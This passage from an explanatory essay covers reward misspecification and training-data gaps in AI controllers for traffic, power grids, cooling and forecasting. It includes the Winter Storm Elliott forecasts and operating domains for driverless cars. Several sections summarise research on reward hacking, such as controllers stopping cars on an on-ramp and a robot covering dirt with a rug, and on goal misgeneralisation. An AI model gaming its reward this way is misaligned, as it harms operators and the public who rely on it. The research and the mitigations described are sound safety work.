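| COVID-19 epidemic | Strictness of social distancing rules | 2 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | Insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Movement and shooting of a plane | 2 | 0 |

Some of the rewards included the right goals but weighted them wrongly, for instance by penalising lane changes too little. Others replaced a goal with a different measure, such as average speed instead of commute time. A third group measured the right thing over too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

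The clearest case involves cars joining a motorway from an on-ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models learned to merge, which slowed the cars on the motorway a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

A hypothetical example shows why this earned more reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 travel at 80 km/h. If they stop, the other 20 travel at 90 km/h and the average speed, counting the two at zero, is 81.8 km/h, so the reward is higher. But over a 2-kilometre stretch, every trip takes 90 seconds if the two merge, while a ten-minute wait on the ramp raises the average to about 135 seconds.

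Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of parameters, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. They also tried longer training, finer control of acceleration and more accurate infection data. More capable systems often earned at least as much of the faulty reward but less of the true one. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, the drop was sudden and occurred at some model size, as the system switched to a different strategy. An operator who tests a small model and extrapolates could therefore miss the problem. A company that upgrades a controller without changing its reward should test it again from the beginning.

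The traffic results are the most convincing, because the true rewards in the epidemic and glucose simulators are open to dispute. In the epidemic simulator, the larger model imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the danger is visible. In the glucose simulator, the faulty reward measured the patient's health and the true one measured the cost of treatment, though many patients would say the two should be swapped.

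A faulty reward can look reasonable in ordinary use. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated even when reward hacking occurred, so checking for a correlation is not enough to rule out hacking.

### Keeping a controller close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations encountered by a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a mediocre controller is not reward hacking if it still beats current practice, but a controller that blocks the on-ramp is. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so the correlation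 did not cover that case.

The definition leads to a guarantee. If both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. It is zero if these frequencies are the same, and very large if the new policy spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 0.5, the true gain is at least 0.72. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 10, the lower bound falls to −1.12, and the operator could lose heavily. The guarantee fails if the new policy enters states that the base policy never visits.

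Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for a large χ² during training. They compared it with a more common penalty that depends only on whether the system's actions in each state are unusual. The table shows true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on unusual actions | Penalty on unusual states and actions | Trained on true reward |
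|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The glucose result shows why states matter. The proxy in that simulator rewarded spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal at any single step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

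These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which an operator may be unable to measure. Staying close to current practice also rules out good new strategies. In the epidemic simulator, the penalised system achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement.

### Repairing a reward with human comparisons

Developers can also correct the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it:

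repaired reward = original reward + g(s, a, s′)

The method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as an older controller. A person then says which of two runs is better. A neural network learns a correction to the reward, g, from these answers, and the cycle repeats. If the original reward already ranks the two runs correctly, the method keeps g near zero. If the ranking is wrong, the method tends to lower the score of the worse run, because most reward hacking comes from rating some behaviour too highly.

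The method matched or beat every alternative on traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and a small grid world, within the number of comparisons tested. After two rounds of correction, it was well ahead on all of them except traffic, where it tied with a method that learns a reward from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policies, so the old controller does not have to be good.

However, a program rather than people generated the answers, using the true reward with some random error. A single run in the glucose simulator has 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days of treatment, and a doctor might struggle to compare two such records consistently. Longer training on the repaired glucose reward also eventually worsened performance, so a repaired reward may still contain errors that further optimisation will expose.

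### A reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

Designers write a reward with certain conditions in mind, and it may give no useful guidance in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the reward they intended.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that crosses a landscape to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass, prefers the robot to stay on dirt, and never thinks about lava. When the robot meets lava, its reward doesn't penalize crossing it.

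In the formulas, φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and a reward is a set of weights on those features. The true weights are w\*, the written weights are w̃, and M is the training environment. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in M:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

The average is over the paths a robot would take in M if it followed w̃, and β is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true weights are w:

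P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the belief held before seeing the reward, φ̃ is the average of the features along those paths, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the written reward does not change the belief about the lava weight.

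The robot must then plan with this uncertainty. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, its average is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will drive straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path whose worst plausible reward is highest, which avoids the lava. In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the reward as written, even when it had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

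By the same reasoning, a reward written for the pumping station's dry years does not reflect how much residents want to avoid floods. A controller designed to account for this would treat a severe storm as a case its reward did not cover.

This caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method is hard to scale because it has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by combining rewards written separately for several environments, but the combined reward still doesn't cover a condition absent from all of them. Even without the algorithm, developers can record the conditions they had in mind when they wrote the reward.

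### Penalties and hard limits

Designers who know that something is dangerous can penalize it in the reward or forbid it outright. Suppose a town needs 130 megawatts (MW) of power. A transmission line rated at 100 MW, but physically able to carry 120 MW, brings in power at €50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A local generator supplies the rest at €80 per MWh in an ordinary hour and €250 per MWh when power is scarce. The reward is reduced by €100 for each MWh carried above the line's rating.

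| | Ordinary hour | Scarce hour |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost with 100 MW on the line | €7,400 | €12,500 |
| Energy cost with 120 MW on the line | €6,800 | €8,500 |
| Overload penalty at 120 MW | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Cost plus penalty at 120 MW | €8,800 | €10,500 |

The controller will break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, so it stays within the line's rating in ordinary hours but overloads the line when power is scarce. If an hour at 120 MW has a 5% chance of causing a failure that costs €1 million, the controller saves €4,000 at an expected cost of €50,000. If power is scarce in only one hour in a hundred, testers may see few overloads or none.

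A penalty above €200 would prevent the overload at these prices, but would fail if local power became expensive enough. A hard limit of 100 MW prevents it at any price. However, if the local generator breaks down, the same limit forces the operator to cut off 30 MW of customers. If the line can safely carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, 20 MW of that cut is unnecessary for those 15 minutes. A hard limit therefore needs an emergency version, and engineers have to decide in advance which limit the controller may break when it cannot satisfy them all.

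Methods for constrained reinforcement learning often turn the limit back into a penalty and raise its weight while violations exceed a threshold. Developers no longer have to guess the weight, but the limit holds only on average, and only if training succeeds. Enforcing the limit at every step requires a separate program that blocks forbidden actions.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows what a hard cap can guarantee in a very small example. A simulated robot earns reward when a sensor stops seeing dirt, so it can either take the dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Every unit of dirt that disappears from view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's grip at the end. If a cap allows at most K units of the last two kinds, then

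true reward ≥ proxy reward − K

in every episode. Osei trained the robot with a fixed penalty and did not test the cap. The penalised robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units, while the original delivered none, but it finished still holding one. It also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit. The guarantee depends on Osei having listed every way to cheat. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar objection to constraints in general: someone still has to specify them correctly.

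### Rewards and limits for a power grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, worked with grid operators to write rewards and constraints for simulated power grids. The system acts every five minutes for a month. It can switch lines and connections within substations, which costs almost nothing, or change the output of power stations, which is expensive. The reward at each step is

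R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

R_survive is a fixed bonus for keeping the grid running. R_overload rises with the spare capacity on the lines and becomes negative when they are overloaded. R_cost is a penalty for energy losses and the expense of changing power station output. The weights α, β and η set the trade-off between these terms.

The benchmark also has versions with explicit constraints. One allows no unmet demand and no islands (parts of the grid disconnected from the rest). Another counts overloaded lines and lines that the simulator disconnects after a prolonged overload, and requires the month's total to stay below a threshold.

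The reward does not penalize wear on switches, although engineers disagree about how often it is safe to operate them. The simulator instead protects the switches by limiting how often the system can act on the same line.

The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived under PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that performed best on the smallest grid. With the "idle" rule, the system does nothing unless a line exceeds 95% of its capacity. The "recovery" rule uses the same threshold and returns the grid to its original layout once the danger has passed.

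| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with random line failures | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The rules came from operators' practice and helped on every grid, even though the systems using them had time for fewer training steps. But on the larger grids, the best of these systems lasted only eight or nine days on average, far short of what a real grid needs.

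A version of PPO trained with constraints failed to control the 14-substation grid and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained systems did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. Penalizing every violation can obscure the signal a system learns from, whereas the idle rule leaves the system less to learn by taking over in easy situations.

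These were standard methods on synthetic data, so specialised systems may do better. The simulator is also easier than reality in one respect, because it only disconnects lines at random, whereas real operators must be able to withstand the loss of any single component.

### A learned controller in Google's data centres

Dharna and colleagues list data centres among the real systems that reinforcement learning has optimised. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that they had given an AI system direct control of cooling in several data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible settings would affect energy use, and chooses settings that save energy within safety limits.

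The data centre's operators write those limits. The AI system checks each action against them and discards any whose effects it can't predict with enough certainty. The local control system then checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and ordinary rule-based control takes over if something goes wrong.

The companies said that within months the system was saving about 30% of cooling energy on average. They said they had restricted it to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. Because the final check is outside the learned system, engineers can tighten a limit without retraining, and an error in the reward cannot push the equipment past that limit.

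## Finding what the training data leaves out

Unlike Google's cooling system, an ordinary forecasting model does not estimate how certain its predictions are. It produces a number for a condition absent from its records just as it does for a normal day. Its developers therefore have to look for gaps in the data themselves, and testing the model on held-back records from the same years and places seldom reveals them.

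### Five kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a rare condition missing from the data. A water company's eight years of records may include no severe drought, so a model trained on them has no examples of how the system behaves when the reservoir falls far below its usual range.

A combination of conditions can be missing from the training data even when each condition is common. An ambulance service may have records of many icy evenings and many big football matches, but none of a match on an icy evening. A model that adds the two effects will be wrong if the ice also slows the ambulances that the match keeps busy.

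Training data sometimes leaves out a place or a sensor. Water companies find leaks by listening to their mains, and sound travels much less far along plastic pipes than along iron ones. A model trained in a district with iron mains may miss leaks in a newer suburb with plastic ones, no matter how many recordings it learned from.

Records can also cover every case but give the outcomes of only some. Suppose a utility has 10,000 pipes, digs up the 1,000 it thinks most likely to crack, and finds 100 cracked. It still knows little about the other 9,000, and a model that treats "no crack recorded" as "no crack" will rate them all as sound. The utility could inspect 300 of the 9,000 at random. If all 300 are sound, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 9,000 are cracked, because if 1% were cracked, the chance of finding none would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. Almost 90 pipes could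 still be cracked. Banks have a similar problem with the payments they block, because they often don't learn which ones were genuine.

Finally, the relationship between conditions and outcomes may have changed since the records began, as it did for electricity demand within days of the 2020 lockdowns. When the change is slower, developers have to choose how much history to use. A cold snap from ten years ago is useful evidence about extreme cold, but it reflects how people heated their homes then. A shorter history is more current but contains fewer extremes.

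### Counting conditions and combinations

Developers can begin by listing the conditions that affect the outcome and dividing each into levels. For electricity demand, the list might include temperature, wind, cloud, humidity, time of day, season, type of day and how fast the temperature is changing. Eight conditions with five levels each make 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Ten years of daily records contain at most 3,653 of them, less than 1%. Developers can't check all the rest, though many are impossible or harmless.

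Checking conditions in pairs is more manageable. Eight conditions with five levels each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 700 in total. Every record covers 28 of these combinations, so fewer than 50 well-chosen records could cover all 700. Real records are not chosen this way, but a short program can list the combinations that never occur. Engineers can then remove the impossible ones and decide which of the others to simulate or collect.

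Covering every pair of conditions still leaves gaps. A failure may need three conditions together, and there are 7,000 combinations of three. The count also leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

A missing combination may also take a long time to occur naturally. If a region has ten public holidays a year, and holidays are as likely as other days to be among the coldest 1%, the expected number of very cold holidays is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. There is then about a 74% chance that three years of training records contain none.

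### Estimating how much is still unseen

There is also a way to estimate how often a system will meet conditions that nobody has listed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking. Developers sort past hours of operation into types of situation and count the types that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of future hours that will be of unseen types is

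share unseen ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (total hours)

If 10,000 hours include 40 types seen once, the estimate is 0.4%, or about 35 hours a year.

This works because the next live hour is in almost the same position as an hour removed at random from the 10,000. The removed hour's type will be missing from the remaining hours only if it occurred exactly once, which has a probability of 40 in 10,000.

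If another 30 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%. The estimate depends on how finely the developers divide situations into types. It also measures only how often unfamiliar situations occur, not how serious they are, so the 35 unfamiliar hours could be harmless or include the worst storm of the decade.

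### Why storms break these calculations

Both calculations assume that cases are independent, but a storm affects many hours, conditions and machines at once.

Counting whole weather episodes is better than counting hours. A 30-hour blizzard adds 30 hours of the same type to the records, so it doesn't count as a type seen once, although the operator has experienced only one blizzard. If the 10,000 hours form 400 episodes of about a day each, and 20 kinds of episode occurred once, the estimated share of future episodes that will be of a new kind is 20/400, or 5%.

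Storms also bring several extremes together. Suppose severe cold, high wind and a sudden fall in temperature each occur on 1% of days. If they were independent, all three would coincide on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If one type of storm brings all three once a decade, they coincide about 270 times as often as they would if they were independent.

Equipment failures follow the same pattern. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, normally loses about 4.7% of its generating capacity to unexpected faults in winter. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) puts the loss at over 24% during the storm of December 2022. If 1,400 equal-sized generators each had an independent 4.7% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the total loss would be 0.57 percentage points. A loss of 24% would then be 34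 standard deviations above the average, which in practice would never happen.

The failures had a common cause, cold weather. *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), a presentation by staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, reports that 1,702 generating units failed at least partly in six days. Owners attributed 41% of the lost capacity to mechanical or electrical problems, but these problems became more frequent as the temperature fell. This was the fifth time in 11 years that cold-weather failures had endangered the US grid.

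### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas. In Charleston, West Virginia, the temperature fell from 7°C to −16°C in six hours. At the worst point, generators with a capacity of 90,500 MW were unexpectedly out of action. Grid operators in the Southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, the largest controlled power cut in the history of the eastern grid. PJM avoided cutting customers off but had to call on emergency generation and ask the public to save electricity.

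Demand was also much higher than expected. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined 64 forecasts of peak demand on 23 and 24 December, made by eight grid operators one to four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many operators normally aim for 3% or less.

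PJM's own figures for the two days are below. The actual peaks include demand that customers cut at PJM's request.

| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 126,968 MW | 121,723 MW |
| Actual peak | 136,010 MW | 131,113 MW |
| Under-forecast | 9,042 MW | 9,390 MW |
| Under-forecast as a share of the actual peak | 6.6% | 7.2% |

PJM's summary gives the error as about 8%, slightly more than these figures imply.

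PJM took a weighted average of forecasts from a suite of models trained on three years of records, and staff then adjusted the result by hand. PJM does not describe these models as machine learning. Other operators relied on similar past days, bought forecasts from outside companies or made manual adjustments. Elliott is therefore evidence about forecasts built on short records, whether or not the software counts as AI.

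According to PJM, the cold was more extreme than anything in its training data, which ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022. The storm came unusually early in the winter, with strong wind, snow and the sharpest fall in temperature in at least ten years. It also arrived on a holiday weekend, and the data had no example of such cold combined with a holiday. Christmas Eve had not fallen on a Saturday since 2016.

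FERC and NERC also found that many operators' models had no similar days to learn from. Most operators used three years of records, and for one, the cold was three standard deviations below its normal December lows. Homes with heat pumps were part of the problem because they switch to electric resistance heating in severe cold, and their hourly demand at −23°C can be four times what it is at 0°C. The temperature also fell so fast that heaters ran continuously instead of switching on and off.

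Inaccurate weather forecasts explain only part of the error. Some operators reran their demand forecasts with the actual temperatures, and the results were still wrong. The models had therefore learned a relation between weather and demand that did not hold in these conditions.

### When experienced staff have the same gap

PJM's staff knew that the storm was coming and that holidays were hard to forecast. On 22 December they raised the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which was still far too low.

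The following day, while preparing the forecast for 24 December, they made a worse mistake. Demand was running below the current day's forecast, and PJM says the team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so. The final forecast was about 2,300 MW below their preliminary figure of 124,000 MW, and more than 9,000 MW below the actual peak.

This inference was reasonable because PJM had tended to forecast too much demand over past holidays at this time of year and had changed its process to correct the error. But those holidays had been milder. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers learned from the same conditions as the model.

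Months earlier, some of the same organisations had planned for higher demand. PJM's extreme winter forecast was 143,782 MW, well above the peak during Elliott. The extreme forecast of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, was 34,363 MW, and the actual record was 33,425 MW. An operator could compare its daily forecast with such a scenario whenever the forecast weather is outside the range of the training data.

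Accurate demand forecasts would have given operators more time to start slow power stations, arrange imports and warn customers. But they would not have prevented the power cuts by themselves. FERC and NERC say better forecasts could not have made up for the huge loss of generation. PJM had scheduled more capacity than actual demand and reserves required, but much of it failed to run.

### What changed after Elliott

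FERC and NERC recommended that grid operators study why they had under-forecast past storms and share what worked. They also advised planning several days ahead for simultaneous errors in forecasts of demand, fuel supply and generator availability. Two operators that had added a margin for forecast error, Louisville Gas and Electric/Kentucky Utilities and Santee Cooper, had the lowest errors on 24 December. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and a permanent margin has the drawbacks of biased forecasts described earlier.

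The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of 14 central states, already had a more systematic method. Its staff group past errors in demand, wind and outage forecasts by the weather in which they occurred. They then estimate how likely several errors are to coincide in each hour of the next seven days, which accounts for the fact that the errors aren't independent. The method still depends on past cases, so a weather group with few or none should count as a warning.

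PJM brought in an independent party to look for ways to improve its forecasts. The next severe cold spell came in January 2024. PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024) reports a peak of 134,777 MW, almost as high as during Elliott, with forecast errors within the 3% target.

The result is encouraging, but this storm was an easier test than Elliott. Four of the five cities PJM compared were less cold than during Elliott. In Columbus, Ohio, for example, the lowest temperature was −14°C, compared with −22°C during Elliott. The storm overlapped with a holiday weekend, but demand peaked on the following Wednesday. PJM does not say why the forecasts were better. The improvement could have come from better models, easier conditions or having Elliott in the records.

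If the improvement came from including Elliott in the data, it may not last. If PJM had kept the same three-year window and moved it forward each summer, Elliott would have dropped out in mid-2026. Developers who need recent data for ordinary days can still keep rare events from earlier years if they adjust for changes in heating and population.

### Removing strong cyclones from a weather model's training data

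The failures during Winter Storm Elliott had so many causes that we can't tell precisely how the missing cold days affected the forecasts. Researchers can measure the effect of missing data more precisely by deliberately removing a condition from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data may not contain one.

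Researchers trained separate versions of FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast the world's weather from historical records, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest on the standard five-level scale of wind speed. Two others lacked these storms in only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic for one version and the western Pacific for the other. The researchers then tested all the versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

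The versions of the model were about equally accurate at forecasting global weather overall, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. It could predict that a storm was coming, but typically forecast only about Category 2 strength. Although it had learned from many weaker cyclones, it could not extrapolate from them to the strongest ones. A coastal authority that relied on it might prepare for a much weaker storm than the one that arrived, and could not detect this flaw from the model's overall score.

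The versions trained without strong cyclones from only one basin did better. They had some skill in forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the model's inputs implicitly contain information about the basin, so it could have learned separate rules for each one.

This suggests that a rare event is less of a problem if something physically similar has happened elsewhere. A grid operator in a mild region might borrow records from a colder one, although electricity demand transfers less well than cyclone physics because insulation and heating differ between regions. The experiment tested only one model and one type of extreme, and researchers still disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather.

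Operators can run the same kind of test on their own systems. A utility with records down to −10°C could remove every day below −5°C, retrain its demand model and check how well the model forecasts demand on those days. This requires only computing time and some staff work, because the records already show the actual demand. A large error would be a clear warning that forecasts at −15°C may be unreliable, but a small error would be weaker evidence that they are reliable, because backup heating might switch on only below −10°C.

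### Several rules can fit the same records

What a model does in a gap depends on which rule it happened to learn. Take the earlier demand forecaster whose records stop at −10°C, and suppose that demand is 100 GW at 0°C and rises by 1.5 GW for each degree below that, to 115 GW at −10°C. At least three rules fit those records perfectly:

| Below −10°C | Possible reason | Demand at −20°C |
|---|---|---|
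| Demand stops rising | Every heater is already at full power | 115 GW |
| Demand keeps rising by 1.5 GW per degree | Homes lose heat at a steady rate | 130 GW |
| Demand rises by 3.5 GW per degree | Heat pumps switch to backup heating | 150 GW |

All three have the same training loss and the same score on held-back records, but at −20°C they differ by up to 35 GW. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the loss function do not determine a single rule.

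The type of model then determines which rule it learns. A straight-line regression will continue the line to 130 GW, while a standard decision-tree model, which predicts averages of its training cases, will stay close to 115 GW. Neither forecast is based on any knowledge of heating, so both will be much too low if the heat pumps switch to backup heating.

During Winter Storm Elliott, most of the grid operators expected the usual holiday drop in electricity demand and didn't get it. A holiday might always lower demand because offices and factories close, or it might do so only in mild weather, because in severe cold the extra heating in occupied homes cancels the saving. Records of mild holidays are consistent with both rules, so they can't be used to tell which is right.

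Models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training can perform differently on kinds of data missing from the training set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One of their examples was a set of models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A hospital that chose one of these models by its test score could not have known how well it would work with a new camera.

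Developers can also look for gaps by training several models that score equally well and comparing their predictions for conditions of concern, such as −20°C on a holiday. They can do this without knowing the true outcome. If the predictions differ widely, the records do not determine which one is right.

Agreement between models is less informative, because similar models tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Ten decision-tree models, for example, would all predict about 115 GW. It is better to include different types of model and ask a heating engineer which of the rules makes sense.

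### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

The same ambiguity can affect which goal a system that takes actions appears to pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained on a correct reward learns behaviour that serves a different goal, and keeps pursuing that goal competently in new conditions. The reward cannot distinguish between the two goals because they coincide in the training data.

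Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent later kept collecting them even when it had more than enough.

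A grid controller could fail in a similar way. Suppose its reward correctly measures how many customers have power, and in every training case it can keep them all supplied by rerouting power so that no line exceeds its normal rating. The controller might therefore learn to keep lines within their ratings even if customers lose power. Suppose that rerouting is not enough one hot evening, but the lines could safely carry the extra power for 15 minutes. The controller would cut off a district, whereas the right goal would have led it to allow the brief overload.

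Goal misgeneralisation can look like reward hacking from outside, but the two need different remedies. Reward hacking earns a high score under the written reward, while the misgeneralising controller earns a low one because customers lose power. Investigators can therefore replay the incident and calculate the reward. If the score is high, the developers need to correct the reward, and if it is low, they should look for missing training cases. However, a low score doesn't prove goal misgeneralisation, since a merely incompetent controller would also score badly.

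Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Goal Misgeneralization* that competence makes these failures more dangerous. A controller that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do a lot of damage, while a confused one may do nothing useful. The remedy can take fairly little effort if developers know which two goals to separate. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common, but somebody first has to notice that the coin is always in the same place.

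Developers can search for such coincidences by listing what else was true whenever the system earned a high reward. For the grid controller, the list would include "no line exceeded its rating". They can then build test cases in which each item conflicts with the real goal.

### Synthetic and simulated data

When training data lacks a condition, the obvious remedy is to create artificial data for it. TVA does something like this for its seasonal planning, according to FERC and NERC. It fits 24 regression models, one for each hour of the day, to the last three years of demand. It then applies them to hourly temperatures going back to 1960 to estimate what demand on the present power system would have been in each hour.

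This method largely avoids the trade-off between long and recent records, because it takes the weather from six decades and the relation between weather and demand from the last three years. But if a day in the 1980s was colder than any in the last three years, the regression still has to extrapolate, because the method adds no evidence about how customers respond to such weather. TVA's extreme forecast did exceed the peak during Elliott, which supports the method, but that is only one storm.

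The operators who reran their forecasts with the correct temperatures still got inaccurate results. If they had used those models to generate artificial cold days, the new records would have contained the same errors. A forecasting model trained on those records would have appeared to have plenty of data on extreme cold, so its developers might have trusted it more.

The same objection applies to generative AI models that learn to produce realistic records. They can help fill in combinations between known cases, but a model trained on ten dry years has no information about how hard it rains in a severe storm. That information has to come from another source, such as the laws of physics, an engineering test or records from another region.

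Physical simulators are stronger in this respect. The developers of the pumping station's controller could use the basin's dimensions, the area that drains into it and the capacity of the pumps to calculate how quickly a severe storm would fill the basin. They would still have to assume how much rain runs off the fields and whether leaves block the drains. Varying these assumptions over a plausible range is safer than simulating one best guess. It also shows which assumption affects the result most, and so what to measure first.

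Adding many artificial storms also changes how common storms appear to be. Suppose that severe storms occur on 1% of days, and that a certain pressure pattern precedes half of the storms but also appears on 2% of ordinary days. When the pattern appears, the true chance of a storm is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 20%

If the developers add storms until storms make up 20% of the training data, the same calculation gives 86%. The model will then raise far too many alarms. To correct this, developers can give each storm a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 in the loss function, and each ordinary day a weight of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. The model still learns from many different storms, but their total weight matches their real frequency. Developers can account separately in the objective for the harm a missed storm does.

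Real rare events are most useful for testing simulated ones. A utility with a single storm like Elliott in its records could first leave it out, train on simulated storms and check the forecast against what happened. If the forecast is poor, the simulator needs improvement. If it is good, the utility can add the real storm to the training data before the next winter, though one success is only weak evidence that the model would forecast a storm with a different cause.

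## Restricting where the system operates and handing over when it is unsure

Some gaps will remain however carefully developers look. An operator can limit the harm by approving the system only for conditions its data and tests cover, and arranging a fallback for all others.

### Writing and enforcing an operating domain

California defines a driverless car's operating domain by its area, road types, speeds, weather, time of day and any other constraints. In *Track 1A Decision*, Baker (2026) proposed requiring companies that run driverless pilot services to publish these limits too. A similar list for the pumping station might look like this.

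| Condition | Approved range | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast for the next 24 hours | 0 to 30 mm, the range in the training records | Program, every hour |
| Age of the forecast | Under 6 hours | Program, every hour |
| Water level gauges | Two gauges agree within 10 cm | Program, every minute |
| Pumps | All working | Program, every minute |
| Paved area that drains into the basin | At most 2% more than in the records | Engineer, every year |

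A program separate from the trained controller should compare the measurements with the limits and take over if any value is missing or out of range. If the pumps need six hours to lower the water in the basin from 3 metres to 1, the program must take over at least six hours before the storm. It should hand control back at a lower limit than the one at which it takes over, say 25 mm instead of 30 mm, so that the station doesn't keep switching back and forth.

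An operating domain defined by a separate range for each input can still include combinations missing from the training data, such as a very cold holiday, so the definition should explicitly exclude them.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to state the operating domain and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. A boundary on a map is fairly easy to enforce because the car tracks its own position, but keeping the car out of roadworks is harder because they move and it has to recognise them first.

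In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from all California freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure and that the DMV cited "recurring incursions". The ban is crude, but a car can obey it without recognising roadworks. When Waymo issued a recall over flooded roads, its interim remedy also narrowed the operating domain.

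### Distance from the training data

An operating domain covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A system can also measure how far each new case is from its training data as a whole.

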